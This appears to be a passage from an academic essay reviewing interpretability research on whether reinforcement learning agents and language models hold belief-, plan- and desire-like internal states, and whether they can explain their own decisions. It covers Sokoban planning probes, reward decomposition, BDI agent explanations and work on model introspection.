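Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough use of both methods on a reinforcement learning agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Good play requires thinking ahead because the player cannot pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

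The agent is model-free, because its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. Its network, a design from 2019 called DRC, has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates these numbers three times before each move, and each update is called a tick. Bush and colleagues trained it on 250 million moves and then probed for two concepts:

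- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto a given square again and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off a given square and, if so, in which direction it will push the next one.

For each square, the answer is up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depend on what the agent went on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode had ended. A probe that reads them from the activations during play is therefore reading a prediction.

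Each probe took as input only the 32 numbers for one square and had only 160 adjustable weights, but the probes still did far better than baseline probes given the board itself. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its prediction for each square at that square.

When the researchers drew the probe's outputs on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes' predictions of the agent's later moves became steadily more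 accurate, as expected if the network was improving a plan.

To test whether the plan guides the agent, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction of travel to the start of the long one. They counted the change as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using randomly generated probes.

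| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes did surprisingly well, and their results varied greatly between probes. The agent has only two sensible routes, so a disturbance on the short one may be enough to send it down the other. The first-layer result for boxes, 56.2% against 31.5%, is therefore fairly weak evidence by itself. The third-layer result for boxes is much stronger, because random changes there almost never worked.

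### How the network makes its plan

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had found plans in a network of the same design. Their probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of the agent's pushes 50 steps before they happened. They used harder levels than Bush and colleagues did, and tried to redirect single moves. Changing the box plan redirected the agent 49.3% of the time on average. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted any alternative direction that didn't immediately ruin the puzzle.

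Their probe for the agent's own route redirected it at best 20.7% of the time, whereas Bush and colleagues succeeded over 90% of the time using the same concept. The tests were quite different, and it is much easier to redirect an agent in a level with two prepared routes than to change an arbitrary move in a hard puzzle. But a later study of the same network showed that the low rate was also partly due to the probe.

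In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network without using probes. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a channel, which is in effect a map of the whole board. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 store future moves. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Directly changing the agent-movement channels redirected the agent 53.2% of the time. The old probe had done worse because it also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with these.

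They then erased what the channels had carried over from earlier ticks. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

Although the network was trained with a model-free method, the weights that connect its channels contain part of a world model. In a "right" channel, they copy a high value from one square to the next square on the right, which is where a box would be after the push. Nobody programmed this rule into the network. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it so that another can replace it. Where two routes conflict at a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

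The study also shows how a preference can exist without any state that represents it. During training, every step cost the agent 0.1 points, and the trained agent does tend to take shorter routes. But the values in the path channels don't fall as a route gets longer. Routes grow by a few squares per tick, so a short one usually connects the box to its target first and then suppresses the alternatives. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. "Because it is shorter" would be a true explanation of why the agent normally takes the shorter route, but the agent could not be reporting an estimate of length, because the network doesn't contain one.

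### Beliefs about what the network can't see

In Sokoban the whole board is visible. When part of the situation is hidden, as in the tiger problem, an agent does best by keeping a belief state. Researchers have asked whether networks learn to do this without being programmed to.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, studied the behaviour of agents with a memory, which they trained on pairs of related tasks. In one pair, only one of two levers gave a reward, and the agent had ten pulls to find and use it. They wiped a second agent's memory after every pull, but from the second pull onwards told it which lever gave the reward. Both agents averaged 9.5 points out of 10. Alver and Precup concluded that the first agent's memory held a belief about which task it was in. This is plausible, but equal scores don't establish it, just as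 behaviour in the tiger problem doesn't show whether an agent stores a probability or a simple count.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) used a version of Q-learning to train several kinds of recurrent network, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next. In one of their mazes, the agent sees at the start whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end of a long corridor, and has to remember this until it gets there. After training, they estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the correct belief state. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing narrows down another, and one bit halves the possibilities.

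A corridor of length 50 gives 102 possible combinations of position and treasure location, so a hidden state could contain at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits about them. The best agents' hidden states contained about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The researchers also added quantities that drifted at random and were irrelevant to the task. During training, the hidden states came to contain more information about the relevant quantities and less about the irrelevant ones.

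This selectivity is good evidence that the hidden states acquired the function of tracking what matters through learning, which is the first condition on the list for belief-like states. However, the correct belief in this maze is always certain, so the task tests memory more than judgement. Lambrechts and colleagues found similar results when 30% of moves went in a random direction, and on a foggy mountainside where the agent knew only its approximate altitude. But they changed nothing inside the networks, and mutual information picks up any statistical relation, however intricate, so it can't show that the belief is in a form that the network uses. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) studied the same question using a model of animal learning, a recurrent network that had to estimate future reward from incomplete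 information.

More recent studies include the missing interventions, mostly in transformers that learn to predict sequences. A typical experiment uses a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a letter at each move. An observer who sees only the letters can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each hidden state, and the experimenters know the correct probabilities at every step.

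In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing language models long strings of letters from 40 such processes. They designed 30 of the processes themselves, so these were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Linear probes recovered the correct probabilities with a peak fit of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. They then overwrote the belief at the last ten letters with a different one, and the models' predictions moved towards what the inserted belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect.

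Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the joint behaviour of simple agents that respond to each other. The networks kept a separate belief about each agent. Replacing one of these beliefs moved the prediction about 98% of the way to the one the new belief implied, although this worked less well for some processes. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) found that a model trained on text with a planted hidden variable also tracked that variable's probabilities, but with more noise than an ideal observer.

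A belief about the hidden state also determines which letter is likely to come next, so overwriting the belief might work only because it overwrites that forecast. Balcells and colleagues found that they could change the rest of the belief without changing the forecast, but they did not establish whether this affected later predictions. If it didn't, the state would serve only one purpose and fail the decoupling condition.

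### Looking for what an agent wants

A plan is a means to a goal, so changing the plan can leave the goal the same. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a bad plan on their Sokoban agent in the 2024 study, it usually formed a better one and carried on solving the puzzle. Changing a desire-like state, by contrast, should change what the agent is trying to achieve.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) looked for such a state in an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. It identified 11 channels that tracked the cheese and edited them to send the agent to other squares. The researchers scored how likely the agent was to follow the path to the chosen square. The score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

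The edited channels may represent the cheese's location, in which case the edit gave the agent a false belief about where the cheese was and left its desire unchanged. Moving the cheese had the same kind of effect as the edit, and nobody would say that moving it changes what the agent wants.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports something closer to a desire. Its agents receive a description of a goal and learn an internal code for every place. When the researchers gave a patch of floor the same code as the goal, the agent went there. When they gave a whole room the opposite code, the agent avoided it during and after training. According to the paper's theory, a place's similarity to the goal acts as an internal reward. This is the only result here that comes close to meeting Schroeder's requirement that the agent's own representation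 of an outcome drive its learning. However, the agent may have gone to the patch because it mistook it for the goal.

Other studies have found representations of goals without yet showing what effect they have. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a network was trained on records of agents pursuing a series of unlabelled subgoals. Probes identified the current subgoal about 50% of the time from the middle layers, compared with 30% from layers nearer the input. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) recovered blurred maps of an agent and its goal from a language model navigating a grid. It attributes many of the agent's mistakes to the blurred maps rather than to a lack of goal-directedness, a distinction that an explanation in terms of dispositions needs.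 It leaves interventions to future work.

One can separate an agent's desire for an object from its beliefs about that object by keeping the object the same and changing how much the agent favours it. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave the model Gemma-3-27B thousands of choices between two tasks, used its choices to calculate a score for how much it favoured each task, and trained a linear probe to predict these scores. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.87.

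They then instructed the model to play an evil character. The probe had scored harmless answers above harmful ones when the model was in its normal role, but now it scored the harmful ones higher. A comparison probe, trained on a separate model that only encodes the content of text, did not reverse its ranking. The first probe's scores therefore seem to depend on how the model evaluates a task and not just on what the task is. Adding this probe's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the model's chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction had no effect.

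This direction is a strong candidate for a desire-like state, because it tracks what the model favours and controls what it chooses. It is less clear whose desire it would be, because the same direction also controlled the choices of other characters the model played, including ones with very different preferences. The researchers found no clear sign of a constant set of preferences behind all the characters.

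Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in the language model Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely its current approach is to succeed. They had the model guess a hidden rule and compared its activations just before and just after it satisfied the rule. Steering towards high value makes the model persist with its approach to a maths problem, and steering towards low value makes it stop and try something else. But raising the value of an option in the user's question doesn't make the model choose that option more often. A Q-value works as both a forecast and a preference, whereas this direction seems to be mainly a forecast, which makes it more like confidence than desire.

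In the newest study, *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether models act on states that they can't read about in the conversation. In one experiment, a model wrote passages about two zones with meaningless names. The researchers then had it process the same text again, and added a pattern of activation associated with good or bad feelings while it processed the passages about one of the zones. They then switched the pattern off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The words were identical in every condition, so only the stored results of the earlier processing differed.

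Five of the seven models leaned towards a zone paired with the good pattern and away from one paired with the bad. Gemma-3-27B, the model with the clear preference direction, was one of the two that showed no robust effect. In the family of models whose training the researchers could follow, the effect was almost absent at first and appeared mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. So training seems to have connected the pattern to the models' choices. But the effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit, which suggests that the models stored "this zone is good" rather than "I felt good there". Berg and Kaiser leave open whether the models feel anything.

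### How much the evidence can bear

*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) gives the clearest warning about probes. Four models played 144 simple two-player games, and probes found a signal in all four showing whether the payoffs favoured a particular action. After the researchers controlled for the payoffs themselves, choices reliably followed this signal only in Qwen2.5-Instruct, and the effect was small, at about five percentage points per standard deviation. The version of that model without the final stage of training contained the same information and made almost identical choices, but its choices did not follow the signal. Two models can therefore behave alike and give the same probe results even though only one of them acts on the information the probe finds.

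An intervention can also change behaviour without changing it in the predicted way. *ManipScope* (2026) replaced internal representations in robot controllers with ones from a run under a different instruction. The robots moved differently, but the tests did not show that they moved towards the other instruction's target. By this standard, the Sokoban and preference experiments are good evidence because the researchers predicted which route or task the agent would choose.

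It is unclear how far the Sokoban results generalise. The network stores numbers for each square of the board, so a plan made of squares is easy for it to learn and for researchers to find. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same mechanisms in four more networks that they trained separately. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in an agent playing a small version of *Pac-Man*, but say it remains an open question whether agents in general learn to plan. The language model studies show that the methods work on much larger systems, but those systems learnt mainly from text, and many of their belief-like states may not come from reward training at all.

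Philosophers such as Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein hold that a belief takes more than information that a probe can decode. The Sokoban plan and the language models' probabilities do offer more, since they control behaviour and change with new information. However, nobody has shown that the Sokoban network could use its knowledge of how boxes move to pursue a different goal, such as keeping boxes away from targets. These experiments also don't test whether a network draws obvious conclusions from its belief-like states, as we expect a person to do. Someone who follows Fodor could accept every result and still deny that the networks have beliefs.

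### What this means for the strong version

These findings count against premise 4, that the three methods only simulate beliefs and desires. A critic can no longer support it by saying that a network trained by reinforcement learning only reacts to its input, because the Sokoban agent contains a plan, and changing the plan changes what the agent does. To keep the premise, the critic needs a demanding theory of belief and desire. However, the evidence for desires in particular comes mostly from language models, and the experiments don't cover Bayesian optimisation, whose estimates are already explicit, or controllers produced by evolutionary algorithms.

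These findings barely weaken premise 5, that the methods have no access to such states. The researchers, not the networks, trained the probes, drew the arrows and worked out which channels meant "right". The Sokoban network uses its plan to choose a move, but it could do this without any record of having a plan.

One habit of the agent might be an exception. Early in a level it sometimes walks in a circle, although each step lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that its plans were less accurate when it began circling than at comparable moments in other levels, and improved faster while it circled. When they made the agent wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent seems to delay when its plan isn't ready. That could mean that some part of the network encodes that the plan is unfinished, which would be a simple form of access.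 It could equally mean that the agent wanders until one route becomes strong enough to direct it, in which case the network needs no information about its plan beyond the plan itself.

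## Access to one's own states and how it is built in

The Sokoban agent acts on its plan, but nobody has shown that any part of its network records that the agent has one. The researchers could still give a disposition explanation of its moves. They explained that the agent took the long route because its plan ran that way, and they confirmed this by changing the plan.

In 2021, Dazeley and colleagues defined a disposition explanation as one that describes the internal disposition behind a decision, whoever gives the explanation. Only the next level, social explanation, involves awareness of mental states. Its definition mentions the agent's awareness of "its own or other actors' mental states". By this scheme, a system that explains its decision by what it knows of its own mind has gone beyond a disposition explanation.

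### An observer, a readout and a self-model

Suppose the cleaning robot went to the kitchen because its dirt estimate for that room was the highest. Its owner could learn this from an engineer who reads the stored estimates. She could also learn it from a readout, a few lines of code that announce the room with the highest estimate when she presses a button. Or the robot could have a self-model, a representation of its own states that it uses in deciding what to do. For example, it might record how far its past estimates were from the dirt it found, and give new estimates less weight when recent ones were far off.

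| Source of the answer | Does the robot give the answer? | Does the robot use the information itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer with a laptop | No | No |
| Readout | Yes | Only to produce the answer |
| Self-model | Yes | Yes, to decide what to do |

Removing the robot's self-model might change where it goes, whereas removing the button would not. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape by moving and sensing the results. When it lost part of a leg, it revised the model and found a new way to walk. The robot modelled only its body, but a model of its motives could affect its behaviour in the same way.

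A readout is enough for a report, because the announcement depends on the estimate. It also gives the robot access to the estimate in a thin sense, because the added code is part of the robot's own program. Premise 5 of the strong version, that these methods have no access to their belief-like states, could therefore be true of a robot before a software update and false after it.

The update would not guarantee true explanations, however. The engineer wrote the sentence "I chose this room because it was the dirtiest", and the code only fills in the room. If a later update made the robot choose the nearest room, pressing the button would still give dirt as the reason. A self-model gives more access but can also be inaccurate, because it is a second representation that can fall out of date.

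### Explanations that need no self-knowledge

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explaining machine decisions by something like beliefs and desires, even when the explanation leaves out most of how the machine works. He focuses on programs trained on labelled examples and on people who want to know whether a decision about them was justified.

Zerilli starts from the kind of explanation we accept from people. A council that bans tall buildings can explain that it thought the ban was necessary to protect local parks. Scans of the councillors' brains would be more complete but much less useful. He argues that if a machine takes over a human official's job, we should hold its explanations to the same standard unless there is a special reason not to. He adds that such explanations are short enough to understand and that we can check them by using them to predict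 further decisions.

He imagines a parole program that treats prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. Someone who knows this rule can predict the program's verdict on an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7. If the program also treated a sibling's conviction for union picketing as a sign of criminality, a prisoner could challenge its decision on that basis alone, whether or not the program had any record of following such a rule.

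Zerilli says that something in our interpretation of the program plays the role that a belief plays in our interpretation of a person, not that the program literally has beliefs. He also concedes that its desires are rather trivial, since its only aim is to assign risk scores. As with the brush-speed search, the belief-like half of the explanation contains most of the information.

Zerilli's standard is a little too lenient for disposition explanations, though. Suppose the parole program uses age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in its data, but receives no information about race. An explanation that cites race might still predict its scores well. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it exposes a real pattern. But it is false as an account of the state that produced the score. Prediction alone can't rule out such cases, but an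 intervention can. If the engineer swaps the robot's estimates for the kitchen and the hall, and the robot then goes to the hall, her explanation has passed a test that the one citing race would fail.

An observer can therefore give a true disposition explanation of a system that knows nothing about itself, so a lack of built-in access does not rule out such an explanation. This does not refute the strong version's conclusion, which is only that the methods cannot explain their *own* decisions.

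### How people and animals compare

People often explain their own decisions wrongly. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people answer such questions with general theories about why someone would choose a thing, much as an onlooker would.

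In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. One man said that he liked earrings, but the woman he had really chosen wore none, so his answer could not have described the reason for his choice.

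In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues from evidence of this kind that we learn about our own beliefs and decisions by interpreting ourselves, with the same faculty we use to understand other people. On his account, we draw on our behaviour and circumstances, as well as inner speech, mental images and feelings. He thinks we know our sensory experience more directly.

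The evidence is compatible with people having some special access to their own states. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know more than observers do about their current sensations, emotions and plans. A shopper can be wrong about why she chose the right-hand pair and still know that she wants stockings. Access may also depend on how people are questioned. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but an interviewer helped participants describe some of their choices. Participants detected 80% of the swaps involving those choices. Even if Carruthers is right that people know their own thoughts by interpreting themselves, they can draw on inner speech that nobody else can hear.

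We normally attribute desires to animals without requiring self-reports. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. The rats pressed less when they next had the lever. Pressing no longer produced food, so the rats couldn't have learned to press less by getting the unpleasant food. Researchers infer that the rats had been pressing because they wanted the food. Similarly, an ethologist explains a vervet monkey's behaviour by saying that it wanted fruit, without a report from the monkey. If this is a good explanation, the fact that a robot doesn't report its aims can't by itself rule out the same kind of explanation for the robot.

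### Programs that store their beliefs and goals

Engineers can build a robot, unlike a rat, with access to its own states, but they have seldom built in access to its aims. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled the papers covered by three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and sorted them by what they try to explain. They counted 192 on an agent's overall policy, 105 on single actions and only 3 on its objective. These counts understate the interest in aims, since some methods for explaining actions also refer to rewards.

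Belief-desire-intention agents have the most direct access to their own states. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* describes an intention as a desire that the agent has adopted for active pursuit. Intentions must be consistent with one another, although desires may conflict. In each cycle, the program takes in sensor readings, revises its beliefs, generates desires and filters out those that its beliefs make unrealistic. The step that generates desires also takes the current intentions as input, so the program uses information about what it is already pursuing rather than only reporting it.

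Some of these agents explain themselves from logs of their past states. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues (2022), in *Why Bad Coffee?*, use two records, a trace of the actions performed and a "goal tree" that breaks each goal into smaller goals and finally into actions. Their example is Jo, an academic visiting another university, who has three ways to get coffee:

| Option | Condition | Quality | Cost |
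|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen machine | A staff card is available | Bad | Free |
| Ann's office | Ann is in | Good | Free |
| Shop | Jo has money | Very good | High |

Suppose a program in Jo's position goes to the shop, and someone asks why. The method looks up the condition that made going to the shop possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and the program's preference for the shop over any other possible option. If Ann is out and a staff card is available, the answer is that the program had money, Ann was not in her office, and it preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. The researchers call the last part a "valuing", the psychologist Bertram Malle's term for a reason that expresses liking or disliking. If the program had tried Ann's office first and failed, the answer would mention that too.

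Even if the belief that Ann was out were false, this answer would still be right, because the belief would still have caused the trip. A more serious error is possible because the method reconstructs the choice from the tree afterwards, so its answer is true only if the program really chose by those preferences. If the program took the first available option on a list, the remark about better coffee would not be a report, just as the man's remark about earrings was not.

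### Reward split into named parts

Reward decomposition keeps apart the gains and losses that an ordinary Q-value adds together. The designer divides the reward into named types, and the agent learns a value for each type c:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The robot that goes round the room to avoid a vase might have these values:

| Route | Dirt | Breakage | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, past the vase | 8 | −5 | −1 | 2 |
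| Round the room | 8 | 0 | −3 | 5 |

The robot takes the long route because its total is higher. The columns show that the long route loses 2 more for time but 5 less for expected breakage. If an engineer changed the −5 to −1, the direct route would total 6 and the robot would take it. These stored parts add up to the number the robot acts on, whereas the belief map described earlier records an agent's expectations without influencing its choices.

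The agent learns each part with a rule much like the Q-learning update, but it must use the same next action to update all the parts. Otherwise it would calculate the dirt value as if the robot would from then on act only to clean up dirt, and the breakage value as if it would act only to avoid breakage. Since the robot will not act in either of these ways, the parts would not add up to the total reward it can expect.

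Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built an agent for a simple tank game. At each decision it had to attack one of four quarters of a map, gaining points for damage to enemies and losing them for damage to itself or its allies. A separate neural network predicted each of six types of reward, and the agent chose the action with the highest predicted total. The researchers displayed the six predictions for each action as bars.

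The bars accurately showed the agent's estimates of the future, but those estimates were wrong. After training, the agent apparently never attacked an ally if it had another option, yet it expected heavy losses from damage to allies even when it was attacking an enemy. During training, it had explored by making random moves, at first 90% of the time and eventually 10%, and some of these hit allies. The training algorithm, SARSA, learns the value of behaviour that includes such moves, so the expectation of harm remained after the random moves stopped. The researchers called this "paranoia".

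The names can also be wrong. "Breakage" is the engineer's name for the reward that trained one part of the robot. If every fragile object in training was blue, that part may have learnt to respond to blue things. The bar would then show the part's output accurately but under a misleading name.

### Switching between objectives

With reward decomposition, all the parts of the reward count at once, whereas other agents pursue one objective at a time and store which one is active. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes hierarchical agents, in which a high-level policy chooses between low-level policies that each handle one sub-task. In some, the sub-tasks have symbolic labels or descriptions in ordinary language. Of the survey's 20 works on hierarchical policies, 12 focus on making the policies interpretable, and the other 8 mainly aim to improve performance.

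Suppose the cleaning robot can clean, recharge or keep clear of people, and it switches to recharging when its battery falls below 20%. If it leaves the kitchen half-finished, it can report its active objective by reading one stored variable. Changing that variable would change what the robot does. The high-level policy may also need to read the variable, for example to stop the robot from turning back to the dirt halfway to the charger. In that case the robot uses the fact that it is pursuing a particular goal.

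The owner knew that the robot was for cleaning, but she would learn from this report that it had stopped trying to clean. This is consistent with the 2021 paper, which dismissed disposition explanations only for systems with a single goal.

The report can still misdescribe the policy's aim. Suppose a low-level policy labelled "get the coin" had instead learnt to run to the right, as one of the CoinRun agents did. The stored variable would correctly identify which policy was active, but the label would give the wrong aim.

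### Intentions attributed from outside

Many agents have none of these features, and their owners may not be able to inspect their internal workings. Intention-aware policy graphs are meant for such cases, and test proposed desires against a record of the agent's behaviour. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) define each proposed desire as an action to perform in certain circumstances. The agent's intention score in a given situation is the probability, estimated from the record, that it will fulfil that desire.

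For the robot, a proposed desire might be to dock when its battery is low and the charger is beside it. Suppose that with a low battery it leaves the kitchen for the charger 80% of the time, and docks on 90% of those trips. If it never docks otherwise, its score in the kitchen is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The user sets a commitment threshold, below which the method attributes no intention. The method would therefore attribute an intention to dock at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.8. A lower threshold explains more of the behaviour but leads to more false attributions.

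The researchers tested the method on agents playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes. In one common situation, an agent was holding a dish in front of a finished pot, but its score for serving the soup was only 0.505. Its partner was standing near the dishes and might have been fetching one too. If the partner then found no soup to collect, it would get stuck holding the dish and stop cooking. About half the time, the agent left the serving to its partner. Nobody had programmed this habit, and the graph helped the researchers find it.

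The answer can be wrong because the score measures only the agent's success. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) points out that a high score may mean that the agent favours an outcome, that the outcome is easy to reach, or both. A robot that moves aimlessly around a tiny room with a charger in it will probably end up docking. Montese proposes calculating the highest score the agent could reach by always choosing the best actions. If that maximum is 0.75, a robot with a score of 0.72 is doing nearly everything it can to dock. If the maximum is 1, the same robot is passing up chances to dock. Montese also notes that existing methods can't yet explain how an agent weighs several intentions that it pursues together.

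The graph can only test desires that somebody has thought of, and the results are still an observer's inferences. But Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that the recipient of the explanation need not be human. An engineer could give the robot a graph of its own behaviour and let it look up the scores. The robot would then know its aims by interpreting what it does, which is roughly how Carruthers thinks people know their decisions, though the robot would have no inner speech to draw on.

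### What people make of the explanations

A true explanation is useful only if people can learn something from it. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of a decision about coffee. One followed Maaike Harbers's earlier approach and gave the goal and the belief that made the action possible, such as "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room". People preferred explanations that combined beliefs with valuings or gave a specific valuing, such as that the chosen coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's.

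In a second survey, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023, *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*) asked participants to imagine that a phone assistant called SAM had unexpectedly bought them a bus ticket home, and to rank five explanations with different components. The researchers then estimated how each component changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation.

| Component | Example | Change in the odds |
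|---|---|---|
| Valuing | The bus is the fastest way home, which matters most to you | +1,002% |
| Belief | No bicycle was available | +127% |
| Desire | I wanted to allow you to catch the bus | +72% |
| Link to a later step | You needed a ticket to take the bus | −69% |

The most popular explanation contained beliefs and a valuing but no desire. This partly supports the view that people gain little from hearing a goal they could have guessed. They seem more interested in why the system chose one way of reaching it over another. But adding a desire still made an explanation more popular, and the effect did not differ significantly from that of adding a belief. The result for links is less certain, because only the longest explanation contained one, and people may have disliked it for its length.

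Anderson and colleagues tested people's understanding more directly, rather than their preferences. They recruited 124 people without AI training to watch the tank agent make 14 decisions. One group saw only the game, another also saw the reward bars, a third saw images highlighting what most affected the agent's predictions, and a fourth saw both the bars and the images. Participants then described how the agent made its decisions. The group that saw both the bars and the images gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw only the game. The two groups that saw reward bars, taken together, also did significantly better than the two that did not. Only eight people noticed the agent's paranoia, and all of them had seen the bars.

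The bars were less helpful for predicting what the agent would do next. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved over time. At three decisions, the people with the most information predicted worst and those with the least predicted best. Some said they had tried to take everything into account and lost track of the main factor.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested how well people could judge which types of reward an agent cared about more. It reports that reward decomposition improved their answers in both a driving game and a game with pills and ghosts. Adding a summary of the agent's behaviour did not produce better results than reward decomposition alone.

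In the *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment by Towers and colleagues, people had to identify an agent's goal with the help of different explanations. The results show that people's ratings of their own understanding can be a poor guide to how useful an explanation is. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their understanding at 3.56 for a video and 3.50 for a description of the next action, but the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. A forecast of future rewards received the lowest rating, 3.01, but produced the second-best results.

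That forecast also shows why it matters to name the parts of a reward. It helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. This was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from a minus sign alone. For the other three goals, people did little better than chance. The forecast broke down the expected reward by time, not by type, so people could see how much reward the agent expected and when, but not what for.

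## Whether language models can report their own states

The agents that played the tank game, *Overcooked* and *Ms. Pac-Man* could not answer questions, so people had to learn about their aims from charts, graphs and videos. People can ask a large language model directly. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They often train it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. If someone asks the model why it recommended a flat, it will give a reason in fluent English, although nobody has written a readout for it.

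The same training makes that reason hard to trust. The model learned from text in which people often explain their actions, so it can produce a plausible reason without using any information about its own processing, much as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings.

### What a true report requires

According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a model's description of itself should be taken seriously only if it is accurate and, like any report, depends causally on the state it describes. A model may meet only the first condition if, for example, it correctly describes itself as a transformer because it learned that sentence in training.

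Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a system's accurate description of its own state as introspection if a causal process links the description to the state. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the causal link can be too indirect. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping volunteer's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she says that she has a fever, she is right, and her answer depends on her temperature, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore also require "privileged self-access", meaning that the system learns about its state by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026)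 uses hunger as an example of such access, since people know that they are hungry without having to watch what they do.

The volunteer's answer is still a report in the ordinary sense, but asking her has no advantage over reading the thermometer.

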